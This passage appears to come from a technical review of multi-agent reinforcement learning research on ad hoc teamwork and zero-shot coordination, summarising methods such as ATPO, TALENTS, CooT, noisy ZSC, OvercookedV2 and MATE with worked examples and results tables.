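| Pursuit, unknown task and partner | 84.4 | 82.7 | 35.3 | 20.7 |
| "Pentagon" map | 90.6 | 81.2 | 53.3 | −45.9 |
| "CIT" map | 85.1 | 75.7 | 69.9 | −81.3 |
| "MIT" map | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 | −71.4 |
| Overcooked | 39.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | −46.8 |

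Ribeiro and colleagues measure success on a scale from random actions to an agent that knows the task and sees everything, and ATPO scores at least 84% in every domain. An agent that chooses among the stored policies at random is a better baseline, because comparing ATPO with it shows how much ATPO gains from identifying the right hypothesis. ATPO closes 87% of the gap between this baseline and an agent that knows the hypothesis on the open grid, 96% in the pursuit game, and only 38% on the CIT map. On the MIT map and in Overcooked, choosing policies at random works about as well as ATPO, so these domains provide little evidence about whether identification helps.

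ATPO also needs a complete table of probabilities for every hypothesis. On the largest map, solving a single model took about 12 hours. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tables with a recurrent network. The researchers record the agent's actions and observations with each known team and task, and train the network to identify which combination produced each record. They report that it identifies known teams and tasks in foraging and hunting games with up to 970,200 states, about 200 times as many as ATPO's largest domain.

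### When the true task is not on the list

The tasks and teammates in these studies are unknown only in that the agent doesn't know which hypothesis on its list is true. In the 2023 tests, every trial used a model from ATPO's list. Ribeiro and colleagues state that RecBayes does not handle entirely new teammates or tasks.

The agent can infer the wrong target when the right one is missing from its list. In a version of the example with a third lever, C is the target, but the agent's list contains only A and B, and C looks just like B on camera. The partner is careful and usually pulls C. If the camera appears to show B in eight of the first ten rounds and A in the other two, Bayes' rule gives an 88% probability that B is the target. If this pattern continues, the agent will become almost certain of the wrong answer. It will pull B and earn nothing, and it won't discover the mistake because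 it doesn't see rewards.

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so their probabilities add up to 1 even when all of them are wrong. A longer list is more likely to include the correct hypothesis, but it can lower performance. When Ribeiro and colleagues increased the number of hypotheses on the open grid from 2 to 32, performance declined slightly but stayed above 70% on their scale.

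Other methods depend less on a complete list. *TEAMSTER* (Ribeiro, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) learns separate models of the environment and of the teammates' behaviour. It can keep updating its environment model as teams change, but it has to observe the full state and its teammates' actions. *ATSIS* infers which part of the job each teammate is doing without modelling their behaviour, because such a model may be inaccurate.

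### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A list of tasks is also awkward when goals differ by degree. *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies battles in the video game StarCraft. Some partners are rewarded mostly for keeping their side alive, others mostly for damaging the enemy, and many for something in between. The agent can see what its partners do but not their rewards. In the simplest version, the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known components, and the agent has to infer the weights.

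Before the agent meets its partners, the researchers choose many sets of weights at random. They train stand-in partners for each set, record how they act, and train the agent to play alongside them with the weights as an extra input. When real partners arrive, the method compares their actions with the records. For a candidate reward R, it estimates the likelihood of action a after observation o as proportional to

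Σⱼ K((o, a), (oⱼ, aⱼ)) × K_R(R, Rⱼ) / Σₗ K_R(R, Rₗ).

Record j contains a stand-in's observation oⱼ, its action aⱼ and its reward function Rⱼ. K measures how similar two observation-action pairs are, and K_R how similar two reward functions are. The formula therefore measures how often stand-ins with a reward function close to R took a similar action in a similar situation. Multiplying these likelihoods together for all the partner's actions, and then by the prior probability of R, gives the new probability of R up to a constant. The agent then feeds its estimate into the policy it has already learned, so it needs no further training.

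Suppose that in some situation, stand-ins with a weight of 0.2 on damage attacked 10% of the time, those with 0.5 attacked 40%, and those with 0.8 attacked 90%. If the three weights start out equally probable and the partner attacks, their probabilities become 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64. The most probable weight is 0.8, but the average weighted by probability is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on the most probable reward does not guarantee the best policy, and that the estimate needs to be correct on average.

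They also claim that with unlimited records and observations, and a prior that does not exclude the truth, the probabilities concentrate on the right answer. They add that a Q-learner using the inferred rewards then reaches the best policy with probability 1, under the usual conditions on its learning rate.

The first step proves only that the probabilities concentrate on rewards that would produce the same behaviour as the true one. If a partner fetches a bowl for both soup and salad, its helper can't tell which dish it wants by watching it fetch bowls, but may need to know. The final guarantee therefore requires different rewards to produce different behaviour, at least where the difference matters to the agent. It applies to Q-learning in a finite problem, but the experiments used neural networks trained by other methods.

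The experimental results are still good. On one StarCraft map, the researchers tested the agent with 11 kinds of partner, including mixed teams. It averaged 2.31 points, and with nine of the 11 kinds it beat every comparison agent. Among the agents trained for many rewards that did not infer the current one, the best averaged 1.80. An agent that always played aggressively averaged about 2.1, so inference was not needed for much of the score on this map. The benefit of inference was clearer with a team that was half cautious and half balanced, where the inferring agent scored 1.98 and the best agent with a fixed style scored 1.21. In a separate chasing game, partners changed their behaviour every 20 training periods, and the agent adjusted within 5 to 10 periods.

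### Learning a response from recent episodes

An agent may not need to identify its partner's goal if it can learn directly how to respond. *CooT* tests this idea with Coordination Transformers. Both players receive a shared reward, but the partner also has a private reward for certain events. For example, one partner avoids picking up dishes, while another tends to stand still.

The researchers trained 36 partners with different private rewards, and trained a companion agent for each to be its best match. They then showed a transformer five episodes played by one such pair, and it had to predict what the companion would do in a separate situation from the game. Because this situation did not follow on from the episodes, the transformer could not succeed just by continuing them.

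The transformer starts with an empty record for each new partner. It adds each episode when the episode ends, and once the record is full, the newest episode replaces the oldest. The network's weights stay fixed. The record also includes rewards, so this setup doesn't test learning from behaviour alone. But in these kitchens a reward comes only when someone delivers a soup, and most of the record shows what happened between deliveries.

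Across five Overcooked kitchens with 10 to 15 new partners each, the transformer averaged 68.8 points, and the best alternative in the main comparison averaged 56.3. The transformer's average was only 57% of what the partners' own companions achieved. Its advantage was largest in a kitchen with several recipes, where the transformer scored 46.0 and the next best agent scored 30.2. In two other kitchens, an agent that kept no record of earlier episodes scored slightly higher.

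Scores rose over the first 15 episodes and then levelled off. When the researchers switched partners without warning, the transformer took one to six episodes to recover. It did worse when it kept more than five episodes, probably because older episodes were a poorer guide to its partner's current behaviour. In a study with 36 people, the transformer earned 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half the participants named it their best partner.

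The new partners in *CooT* came from the same training process as the familiar ones, which may be why its transformer adapted to them while Jing and colleagues' transformer barely adapted to new partners. The two studies also used different kitchens, so this explanation is hard to confirm.

### Strategies learned from data

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method that creates its own hypotheses about a partner's strategy. One network compresses stretches of recorded play into a few numbers, and a second network predicts the player's next actions from them. Players with similar habits tend to get similar numbers, so a clustering program can sort them into strategy types. The agent then learns how to respond to each type by practising with artificial partners of that type.

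During play, TALENTS gives each type a weight and updates the weights after every partner action. If type c gave the action a probability of p_c, the update is

v_c = w_c p_c^η / Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ^η, followed by new w_c = (1 − α)v_c + α/K.

K is the number of types, and η controls how strongly each action counts. At η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step spreads a small share α of the total weight evenly across all types, in case the partner has changed strategy. The agent responds to whichever type has the most weight.

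The second step matters when a type has looked wrong for a while. Suppose there are two types, X and Y, and the partner takes ten actions that are each four times as probable under X. Bayes' rule alone then gives Y a probability of about one in a million. If the partner switches to Y, and each action is now four times as probable under Y, returning to even odds takes ten actions. With α = 0.1, Y's probability never falls below 5%, and two actions put it ahead. In simulations where the partner changed halfway through, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to adjust and lost points.

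*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter account of the method. It reports average scores with 12 new artificial partners in four kitchens. TALENTS averaged 431. GAMMA, which also practises with generated partners but does not sort them into types, averaged 323. An agent trained directly with a population of partners averaged 195.

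The ranking was different in a kitchen where each cook has a fixed set of jobs. The directly trained agent scored 70 there, and TALENTS scored 28. The researchers suggest that TALENTS practised with too many ineffective partners and so earned too few rewards to learn from. Its training program made the problem worse by selecting difficult partners more often. Teiletche and colleagues' program, which helped agents in other kitchens, selects partners in a similar way.

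The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each person played in one of three kitchens, with one four-minute round for each of the three agents. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed, since people take only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both other agents (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated its teamwork as more fluent and trusted it more than the directly trained agent. Judging from the reported statistics, about 85 participants remained in the score comparison and just over 60 in the ratings after the researchers removed inactive players and careless survey answers. With only four minutes per agent, the study doesn't show how the partnerships would develop over a longer time.

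Both accounts claim that when a partner uses a truly new strategy, TALENTS does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy it knows. The mathematical guarantee they cite covers only the agent's predictions of its partner's actions. It limits how much worse these can be than the predictions of the best sequence of known types, provided the partner doesn't change too often. It does not limit how many points the team can lose, because a small difference in behaviour may call for a very different response. The researchers expect TALENTS to work only with partners who behave much like those in its training data.

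### When the partner is out of sight

TALENTS has to see its partner's actions, because it updates its weights by checking its predictions against them. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cooking game but lets the agent see only a 7 × 7 area around itself. The agent continually estimates where its partner is and what the partner will do next. The researchers correct these estimates during training using the partner's real positions and actions, but during play the agent has to rely on what it has seen.

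In an open kitchen, this agent scored 249, compared with 166 for the best alternative. A basic version scored 163. Adding only the estimates raised this to 183, and adding only a better way of generating practice partners raised it to 182. With both additions the agent scored 249, perhaps because estimates about a partner are more useful to an agent that has practised with a wider range of partners.

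The researchers also tested the trained agent with its estimates blanked out. This changed its actions most soon after the partner left its view, and less once the partner had been gone for a long time. The agent lost the most points with the partners that spent the most time out of sight. In a kitchen with fixed jobs, the full method scored 25.4 and the best alternative 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error. When 66 people played with three agents, they ranked the full method first most often.

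### Behaviour and reward as evidence

An agent can infer a goal from its partner's behaviour before anyone has reached it. On Ribeiro and colleagues' open grid, each step subtracts one point until both players reach their goals. An agent learning only from rewards would therefore discover the goals by reaching them, too late to use the information. ATPO could usually identify the goals before the players reached them.

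Suppose the partner in the five-lever game knows the target and always pulls it. An agent that sees only rewards can find the target in 3 rounds on average by trying the levers in turn. If it can also see the partner's pull, it needs only 1.8 rounds on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly in round 1 and can copy the partner in round 2.

Inferring the goal from the partner's actions works only if the partner knows the goal and acts on it. Suppose there are five levers, and the partner pulls the target with probability r and is equally likely to pull any of the others. After one pull, the probability that the partner's lever is the target is r. A partner that is guessing has r = 0.2, so its pull provides no information. An agent that wrongly assumes r = 0.9 for this partner will be 90% sure that the lever it saw pulled is the target, but will be right only one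 time in five. If both players make this mistake, they can settle on a wrong lever, each taking the other's choice as confirmation.

Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly assume that the teammates know the task. Zhang and colleagues assume that partners act to maximise the hidden reward. The next section covers kitchens in which only one cook sees the recipe. That cook has the necessary knowledge but still has to act on it where the other cook can see.

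Reward can correct a wrong inference from the partner's behaviour. An agent that sees both the partner's pull and the reward can try the same lever and rule it out after one failure, however confident the partner seemed. ATPO never sees a reward, so it cannot make this correction.

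## Simulations: pairing agents that were trained separately

A scripted partner plays the same way with every agent, so when a capable script and a learning agent fail together, the agent has misinterpreted its partner's behavior. In cross-play, both agents have learned with different partners. Two skilled agents can then fail together because either may have habits that only its training partner can interpret, and each may be trying to adapt to the other.

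### What a cross-play score measures

Researchers usually run the same training program several times and pair the resulting agents. With S training runs, they compare two averages:

SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²) and XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²).

Here πᵢ¹ is player 1's part of the policy from run i, and J is the expected total reward. Ten runs give ten self-play scores and 90 cross-play scores. A large gap between the averages shows that the agents depend on their training partners. The gap doesn't measure skill, though, since agents that do nothing score zero with everyone and so have no gap.

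In the cooking task from *NestRL*, two cooks have to settle on the same one of three salads. Agents that learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in 18.75% of episodes with partners trained separately. Agents that had settled on different salads were likely to clash, but even agents that had settled on the same salad often failed.

Agents that learn to adapt can have the opposite problem, because each may wait for the other to choose a salad. *NestRL* also tested five existing kinds of adaptive agent, which had trained with partners that each made only one kind of salad. They succeeded about 95% of the time with partners of that kind, but only 35% to 56% of the time with partners that could adapt too. Training with fixed partners teaches an agent to wait and see what its partner is making. When the same five kinds of agent trained with adaptive partners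 instead, success rose to between 68% and 92%. *NestRL*'s own agent learned to commit first, which it did in 80% of episodes. Two agents of this kind could still fail to coordinate, since each might commit to a different salad.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes agents trained with fixed partners as "followers", which adopt whatever convention their partner starts with, even if the partner also knows a better one. *ConventionPlay* instead trains an agent with a mixed population, in which some partners know one convention and others can switch among several. The agent has to find out what its partner can do and steer it towards the best convention they share. Agents trained this way did better than those from existing methods when their partners could follow several conventions.

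Zero-shot coordination is meant for agents from different designers, but most cross-play tests use agents that come from one program and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this matters for Other-Play, the method that randomly relabels the game for each agent. They wrote 22 versions of the program, with different network designs and training settings, and trained eight pairs of agents with each. They dropped half the versions because their agents played too poorly in self-play. Agents from the same remaining version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so using a single program made no meaningful difference. The test covered only one game and one underlying learning algorithm, and one team wrote all the versions, which probably differ less than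 programs from rival companies would.

### Different copies of the same game

In these tests, the designers all train their agents on exactly the same game. Anwar and colleagues drop that assumption. In their noisy zero-shot coordination problem, no agent sees the true game E directly. Agent A receives a corrupted copy, E_A, and agent B receives another, E_B. Both agents know the probability P(E) of each possible true game and how the errors in each copy arise.

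Anwar and colleagues show how to turn this into a standard problem by building one larger Dec-POMDP:

- A state is a pair (s, E), where s is the situation within the true game E.
- The probability of starting in (s, E) is the probability that a game starts in s, multiplied by P(E).
- After the agents act, s changes according to the rules of E, while E itself stays the same.
- The agents earn the reward that E gives.
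- Agent A observes what it would normally see in the game, together with its copy E_A. Agent B likewise sees E_B.

Both agents know the rules of this larger game, so its designers can use any existing method for zero-shot coordination. If the possible games have different sets of situations, the larger game includes every situation from all of them, so that the agents can't tell from the list which game is the true one.

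### Three levers with uncertain payoffs

Anwar and colleagues' simplest experiment uses three levers. For each lever, the computer draws a true payoff from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Two agents each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, both receive its true payoff, and otherwise they lose 2. Each agent sees the three payoffs with random errors added. The standard deviation of these errors, σ, can differ between the agents.

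In one example, the levers' true rewards are 4.6, 6.0 and 3.9. Agent A sees 4.4, 7.0 and 3.5, while agent B sees 2.5, 5.0 and 5.6. If each trusts its own copy, A pulls the second lever and B pulls the third, and they lose 2. If both had pulled the second lever, they would have received 6.0.

An agent should trust its copy less when σ is larger. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate of a lever's payoff is

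5 + [4/(4 + σ²)] × (observed payoff − 5).

With σ = 0, the estimate equals the observed payoff. With σ = 5, the fraction is 4/29, or about 0.14, and B's three observations would become estimates of 4.66, 5.00 and 5.08. B would then have little reason to prefer any lever.

In the repeated version, the agents play 16 rounds with the same levers. They see their noisy copies of the payoffs once, at the start. From the second round on, each agent observes only which lever its partner pulled in the previous round. An agent can remember its own pulls, so it knows whether they pulled the same lever. The description of the game does not list the reward among the observations, so an agent can learn more about the payoffs only from its partner's choices.

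These choices are valuable if the partner is better informed. An agent with σ = 0 can pick the best of the three levers, which yields 6.69 points on average, while a lever chosen blindly yields 5. If the poorly informed agent copies its partner from round 2 onwards, the pair gains about 1.69 points per round, or 25 points over the remaining 15 rounds. When the noise levels differ, the agents can also tell which of them should stay put and which should move, because both know the two levels.

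### Learning to use a better-informed partner

Anwar and colleagues compared three kinds of training. One group trained by ordinary self-play, and its agents coordinated well with their own partners but generally poorly with others. A second group trained with Other-Play on noisy copies, always with the same two noise levels. A third group also used Other-Play, but with noise levels that varied randomly between 0 and 5 from game to game.

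Agents trained at one noise level coordinated well with partners at the same level. When the levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both agents had received the noisier copy, so the better-informed agent's extra information didn't help. In the repeated game, some pairs with noise levels of 0 and 5 still failed to match in the last round.

Agents trained across noise levels did use the better-informed partner. With noise levels of 0 and 5, they did about as well as two agents that both saw the exact payoffs, and nearly all pairs matched by the final round. This advantage disappeared when the agents played only one round, because a poorly informed agent then has to choose before seeing its partner act and can't follow it, even if it has learned how. *Noisy ZSC*, an earlier version of the work, also found that ignoring the noise was especially harmful in repeated games.

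The agents still coordinated well when each saw its partner's noise level with a separate random error, even when the errors had a standard deviation of 2. Another group, trained as if all payoffs were equally likely, matched about as often as agents trained with the correct probabilities.

Training only one of the two agents across noise levels helped much less. When Anwar and colleagues paired such an agent with one trained at a single level, the pair did little better than two agents each trained at a single level. This is probably because following works only if the other agent stays put after a miss. So a designer gains little by preparing an agent for noisy copies unless the partner's designer does the same.

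Adding agents made coordination harder, even without noise. All the agents have to pull the same lever, and the chance of this happening at random falls from 1/3 with two agents to 1/81 with five, the largest group Anwar and colleagues managed to train. With noise, performance fell further.

### Exploring with a partner of unknown speed

Anwar and colleagues also tested a richer task, in which two agents look for mines on an 8 × 8 grid. One mine is always in the same place and gives a reward of 1. Three others move to random squares each episode and give about 10, 10 and 20. Both agents must stand on a mine to collect its reward. Each agent sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself, including its partner if present and a noisy estimate of the value of any mine there.

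The agents also differ in speed. An episode lasts 32 steps. A fast agent acts at every step, a medium one at every second step and a slow one at every fourth. Each agent knows its own speed but not its partner's. A key in the corner farthest from the start triples all later rewards if both agents reach it together. If an agent moves one square at a time along rows and columns, the key is 14 moves away. A slow agent has only 8 actions, too few to get there, and a medium agent has 16, which leaves almost no time to use the key. A fast agent therefore needs to know its partner's speed before it sets out.

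Agents trained with partners of various speeds coordinated better than the others, but they still did not always end the episode on the same mine. In the lever game, an agent sees every move its partner makes, but on the grid it loses sight of its partner once they are two squares apart, and it may have to search for a good mine at the same time.

When paired with other slow agents, slow agents with varied training also earned more than those that had never practised with faster partners. Anwar and colleagues propose that faster partners had led these agents to the richer mines during training, so they later recognised such mines. But the varied training also used a larger group of practice partners, which may account for some of the improvement.

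### Unvisited states in Overcooked

Two agents can get a low cross-play score without having conflicting conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is on and names the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

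The players have nothing to agree on, because an even number means "cat" whichever button Alice presses. But suppose Alice always pressed the same button in training, so that Bob only saw bulbs 6 and 7. If a new Alice then lights bulb 2, Bob has no experience with it. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, and the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with others. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

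Gessler and colleagues suspected that much the same happens in Overcooked. One cook may leave plates in places where the other has never seen them, although both know the same recipe. To test this, they trained ten agents and regularly had every pair play together, saving every tenth state. Each agent then resumed training with itself, starting episodes from randomly chosen saved states. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions in the usual way.

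| Kitchen | Ordinary training, own partner | Ordinary training, other agents | Saved states, own partner | Saved states, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, the agents worked well from the start with partners they hadn't trained with. In the other three, practice from saved states raised cross-play scores considerably and eliminated complete failures. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the coordination problems came from states the agents hadn't visited in training, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

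This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, so conventions may still play a part there. The method is also more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because the saved states came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners. A designer preparing for a real stranger would have no such games.

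The result offers another explanation for the failures in *NestRL* between agents that preferred the same salad. The agents may have met arrangements of food and plates that they had never seen. *NestRL* attributes the failures to private signals that the agents developed in training.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, widened an agent's experience without using its future partners. They trained practice partners that lost points for coming near certain states, so these partners had to find other ways of doing the job. The main agent then learned to play with them under the normal rules. In Counter Circuit, it scored 168 with agents from other training runs, while a version trained without these practice partners scored 38.

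Kang and colleagues' results also show how much the size of a gap depends on the researchers' set-up. In Forced Coordination, their ordinary self-play agents scored 200 with their own partners, almost the same as the 199 scored by Gessler and colleagues' agents. With agents from other runs, Kang and colleagues' agents scored only 10, while Gessler and colleagues' scored 138.

In another of Kang and colleagues' tests, four agents start in the middle of a 5 × 5 grid and have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, so the agents have far more ways to disagree. All the agents can see one another. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their training partners and 77 with agents they had not trained with. With such unfamiliar partners, the best earlier method scored 236 and Kang and colleagues' method scored 957. The other methods' agents scored lower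 because they had not learned to change destination when a partner headed for the same one, even though they could see the partner doing so.

### Hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues then built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which the cooks must exchange information. The computer chooses a recipe at random and displays it on a block in the kitchen. A cook can read the block only from nearby, and in the hardest kitchens only one of the two cooks can get close enough. In the experiments, cooks saw two squares in each direction and started in random positions. A correct delivery earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and the computer drew a new recipe after each correct delivery.

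Because of the penalty, an uninformed cook that works alone and guesses between the two possible recipes earns nothing on average, since it is right only half the time. To do better, it has to find out what its partner knows, and the three types of kitchen allow this in different ways.

In the "grounded coordination" kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to its partner. Pressing the button loses points, as does removing the wall in Cat & Dog. Agents that train together therefore do better by inventing a code that loses no points, such as placing a particular ingredient on the counter, but the button is safer with a partner they haven't trained with.

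The "test-time protocol formation" kitchens have no button, but the cooks receive a signal when a delivery is correct. This lets them form a convention during play, much as players can in Ad-Hoc Conventions, the game with two shapes and two levers. The informed cook might put a plate on the counter for one recipe and leave the counter empty for the other. Its partner has to guess on the first delivery, and the result shows it what both signs mean. This works only if the informed cook uses its signs consistently and its partner is looking for them. A cook that relies on a fixed code learned in training will misread a partner it didn't train with half the time.

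The "demo cook" kitchens have no button or delivery signal. The informed cook can show what it wants by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and its partner has to realise what this means. This action is easier to interpret than a plate on a counter because it is part of making the soup.

Each type comes in a simple and a larger version. Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, practice from saved states, Other-Play and fictitious co-play, which trains one agent with a group of self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of them. The table shows average scores with agents from other training runs.

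| Kitchen | Self-play | Saved states | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Protocol formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the simple protocol kitchen, self-play agents averaged 145 with their own partners and −81 with agents trained separately. The second score amounts to about four more wrong deliveries than correct ones, so these agents would have scored higher by doing nothing. Recordings show them using codes such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they sometimes stopped working altogether or kept delivering the wrong soup.

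Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive average in every kitchen, but it scored just 35 in the simple protocol kitchen even when paired with itself. Gessler and colleagues note that they used only eight practice pairs and that more might have helped. They did not test off-belief learning, which avoids arbitrary codes. They expect it to do well in the kitchens with a button but poorly in the protocol kitchens, where the cooks have to start with an arbitrary sign.

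Practice from saved states tripled the score in the simple demo kitchen, so unfamiliar situations were still a large part of the problem there. In the protocol kitchens, it left every average below zero. These kitchens are better evidence that agents need to notice whether a sign has worked and use it accordingly, as well as recognise a wide range of situations. None of the four methods taught them to do this reliably with a stranger.

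Gessler and colleagues trained Other-Play agents with the names of the two recipe ingredients swapped at random, so the agents could not build a code on the ingredients. In the simple protocol kitchen, the agents still scored 121 with their own partners and −3 with separately trained ones, so they must have found some other private code. That code may well have used positions in the kitchen, because the training did not swap those.

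### Sharing attention

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) later tested this idea in the simple demo kitchen by centring each agent's view on the agent itself. In the earlier set-up, the network received the visible squares at their fixed places on a map of the whole kitchen. With the new view, Other-Play scored 117 with agents from other runs, up from Gessler and colleagues' 47. When Benintendi and colleagues went back to the old view, their agents again developed conventions tied to fixed positions.

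Their main proposal is a method called MATE, which is modelled on the way people follow each other's gaze. Each agent's network produces an attention map that shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. At every step, an agent also receives its partner's attention map from the previous step. The training combines this with Other-Play and adds a penalty:

L = −(1/2T) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₑ qₜʲ(e) log pₜⁱ(e).

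Here pₜⁱ(e) is the share of agent i's attention that falls on object e at step t, and T is the number of steps. The weight qₜʲ(e) is larger the sooner partner j will focus on that object, so the penalty is smallest when an agent looks at the objects its partner is about to look at. The penalty includes only objects that matter to the task, so two agents gain nothing by both looking at the same patch of floor.

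Benintendi and colleagues first tested MATE on a game with five cards. Two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately picks a card, and they score 1 if they pick the same one. Random choices would match 20% of the time. Ordinary self-play agents always matched their own partners, but matched other agents only at chance. Other-Play agents matched at chance with everyone, because relabelling had removed every fixed way to choose a card and they had no other way to agree. MATE agents matched their own partners 87% of the time and other agents 82% of the time.

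All three parts of the method were necessary. Without Other-Play, the agents developed private conventions again. Without the partner's attention map or without the penalty, they did no better than chance.

The comparison favours MATE in one respect, because its agents receive an attention map that in effect lets them communicate, and the Other-Play agents do not. If the agents in the card game could see which card their partner pointed to at each step, the rule for five unlabelled levers would guarantee a match by the third step. MATE's 82% is well short of that. However, its agents had to learn for themselves how to use the maps, and what they learned also worked with partners they had not trained with.

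In the simple demo kitchen, MATE agents scored 132 when paired with agents from other runs, compared with 104 for ordinary self-play agents. With their own partners, MATE agents scored 143 and self-play agents scored 168. Training that strongly rewards agents for keeping their choices random averaged 125 with agents from other runs at its best setting, which is within the margin of error of MATE's score.

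MATE scored 85 points more than the original Other-Play result, but 70 of those points come from centring the view. The attention maps could give only limited help in this kitchen because, to keep the recipe secret, each agent received only the part of its partner's map that covered squares it could see itself. The two views overlapped in 262 of the 400 steps, and the overlap in those steps averaged only 11 squares. In one of those steps, the informed cook returned to the pot with the right ingredient, and its attention drew its partner's attention to that ingredient.

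MATE requires a program that picks out the relevant objects during training, and a partner that shares its attention map. Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with other artificial agents, and their OvercookedV2 tests used only the simple demo kitchen. They leave the protocol kitchens, where the cooks have to give a sign its meaning during play, to future work.

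## Simulations: changing the task as well as the partner

An agent can be tested with a familiar or new partner and on a familiar or new task, which makes four possible tests. Most of the simulations described so far, including those by Kang and colleagues, changed the partner and kept the task the same.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests in one small game. Two agents share a grid with two goal squares and earn a reward when both stand on the same goal square. A new task puts the goal squares in positions that never came up in training.

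With a familiar partner and familiar squares, every method did well. Agents trained on one arrangement of the squares failed on new arrangements, even if they had practised with varied partners. Agents that had practised with copies of themselves on many arrangements coped with new ones, but their scores dropped with a new partner. When both the partner and the arrangement were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had practised with varied partners on varied arrangements.

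### The same team on a new task

In *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Storkey and colleagues (2022) keep the team together and change the task. In their main example, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and each robot sees only a 5 × 5 area around itself. Both robots should go to the same side if all the shelves are there, but split up if there are shelves on both sides.

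To help a team recognise its task, an encoder network reads the observations, actions and rewards so far and compresses them into a few numbers, called a task embedding. A second network, the decoder, takes the embedding together with the current observations and actions, and predicts the next observations and the rewards. Training adjusts both networks to reduce

(predicted − actual observation)² + (predicted − actual reward)² + β × D.

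D measures how far the embedding differs from a standard bell curve, and β sets the weight of this term. The term discourages the encoder from storing details that do not improve the predictions.

The five-lever game with one target shows why this should identify the task. Suppose both players pull lever 3. Without information about the target, the decoder's best prediction is a reward of 0.2, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. If the embedding contains the target, the error can fall to 0. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record anything in the history that helps identify the target.

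Schäfer and colleagues compared three versions. In the independent version, each agent has an encoder that reads only its own experience. In the centralised version, one encoder reads everyone's experience, so the agents cannot act without sharing what they see. In the mixed version, each agent has its own encoder, but the decoder learns from a weighted combination of the agents' embeddings. In one warehouse, the weight shifted towards whichever robot had just found the shelves.

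After the first round of training, the teams trained on a new task with their encoders frozen. The table shows some of the final scores, which are comparable only within a row.

| New task | Trained from scratch | Earlier training, no embedding | Independent | Centralised | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, medium grid | 0.69 | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 2.32 |
| Box pushing, large grid | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
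| Box pushing, penalty for failed pushes | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Small warehouse, two robots | 0.02 | 8.54 | 5.97 | 10.90 | 7.96 |
| Warehouse with shelves on one side | 12.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| Foraging, two agents, penalty for failed attempts | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Embeddings helped most in box pushing, where the box moves only if both agents push together. When failed pushes brought a small penalty, agents without embeddings gradually stopped pushing. The centralised version did best in most warehouses, probably because each robot sees so little alone. But robots first trained in a warehouse with shelves on both sides did far worse in a one-sided warehouse than robots trained there from scratch. In foraging, training from scratch also gave the highest score on five of the six new tasks.

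It is less clear that the embeddings helped by identifying the task. In box pushing, the first round of training used only one task, so the encoder was not trained to tell tasks apart. The further training also ran for 20 million steps, compared with 5 million in the first round. In the warehouses, the centralised encoder gave a two-sided layout clearly different embeddings from the one-sided layouts it had trained on. Yet the centralised team scored 3.45 there, while the team without embeddings scored 7.06. Recognising the new layout did not obviously help the robots work in it, though results varied a lot between runs.

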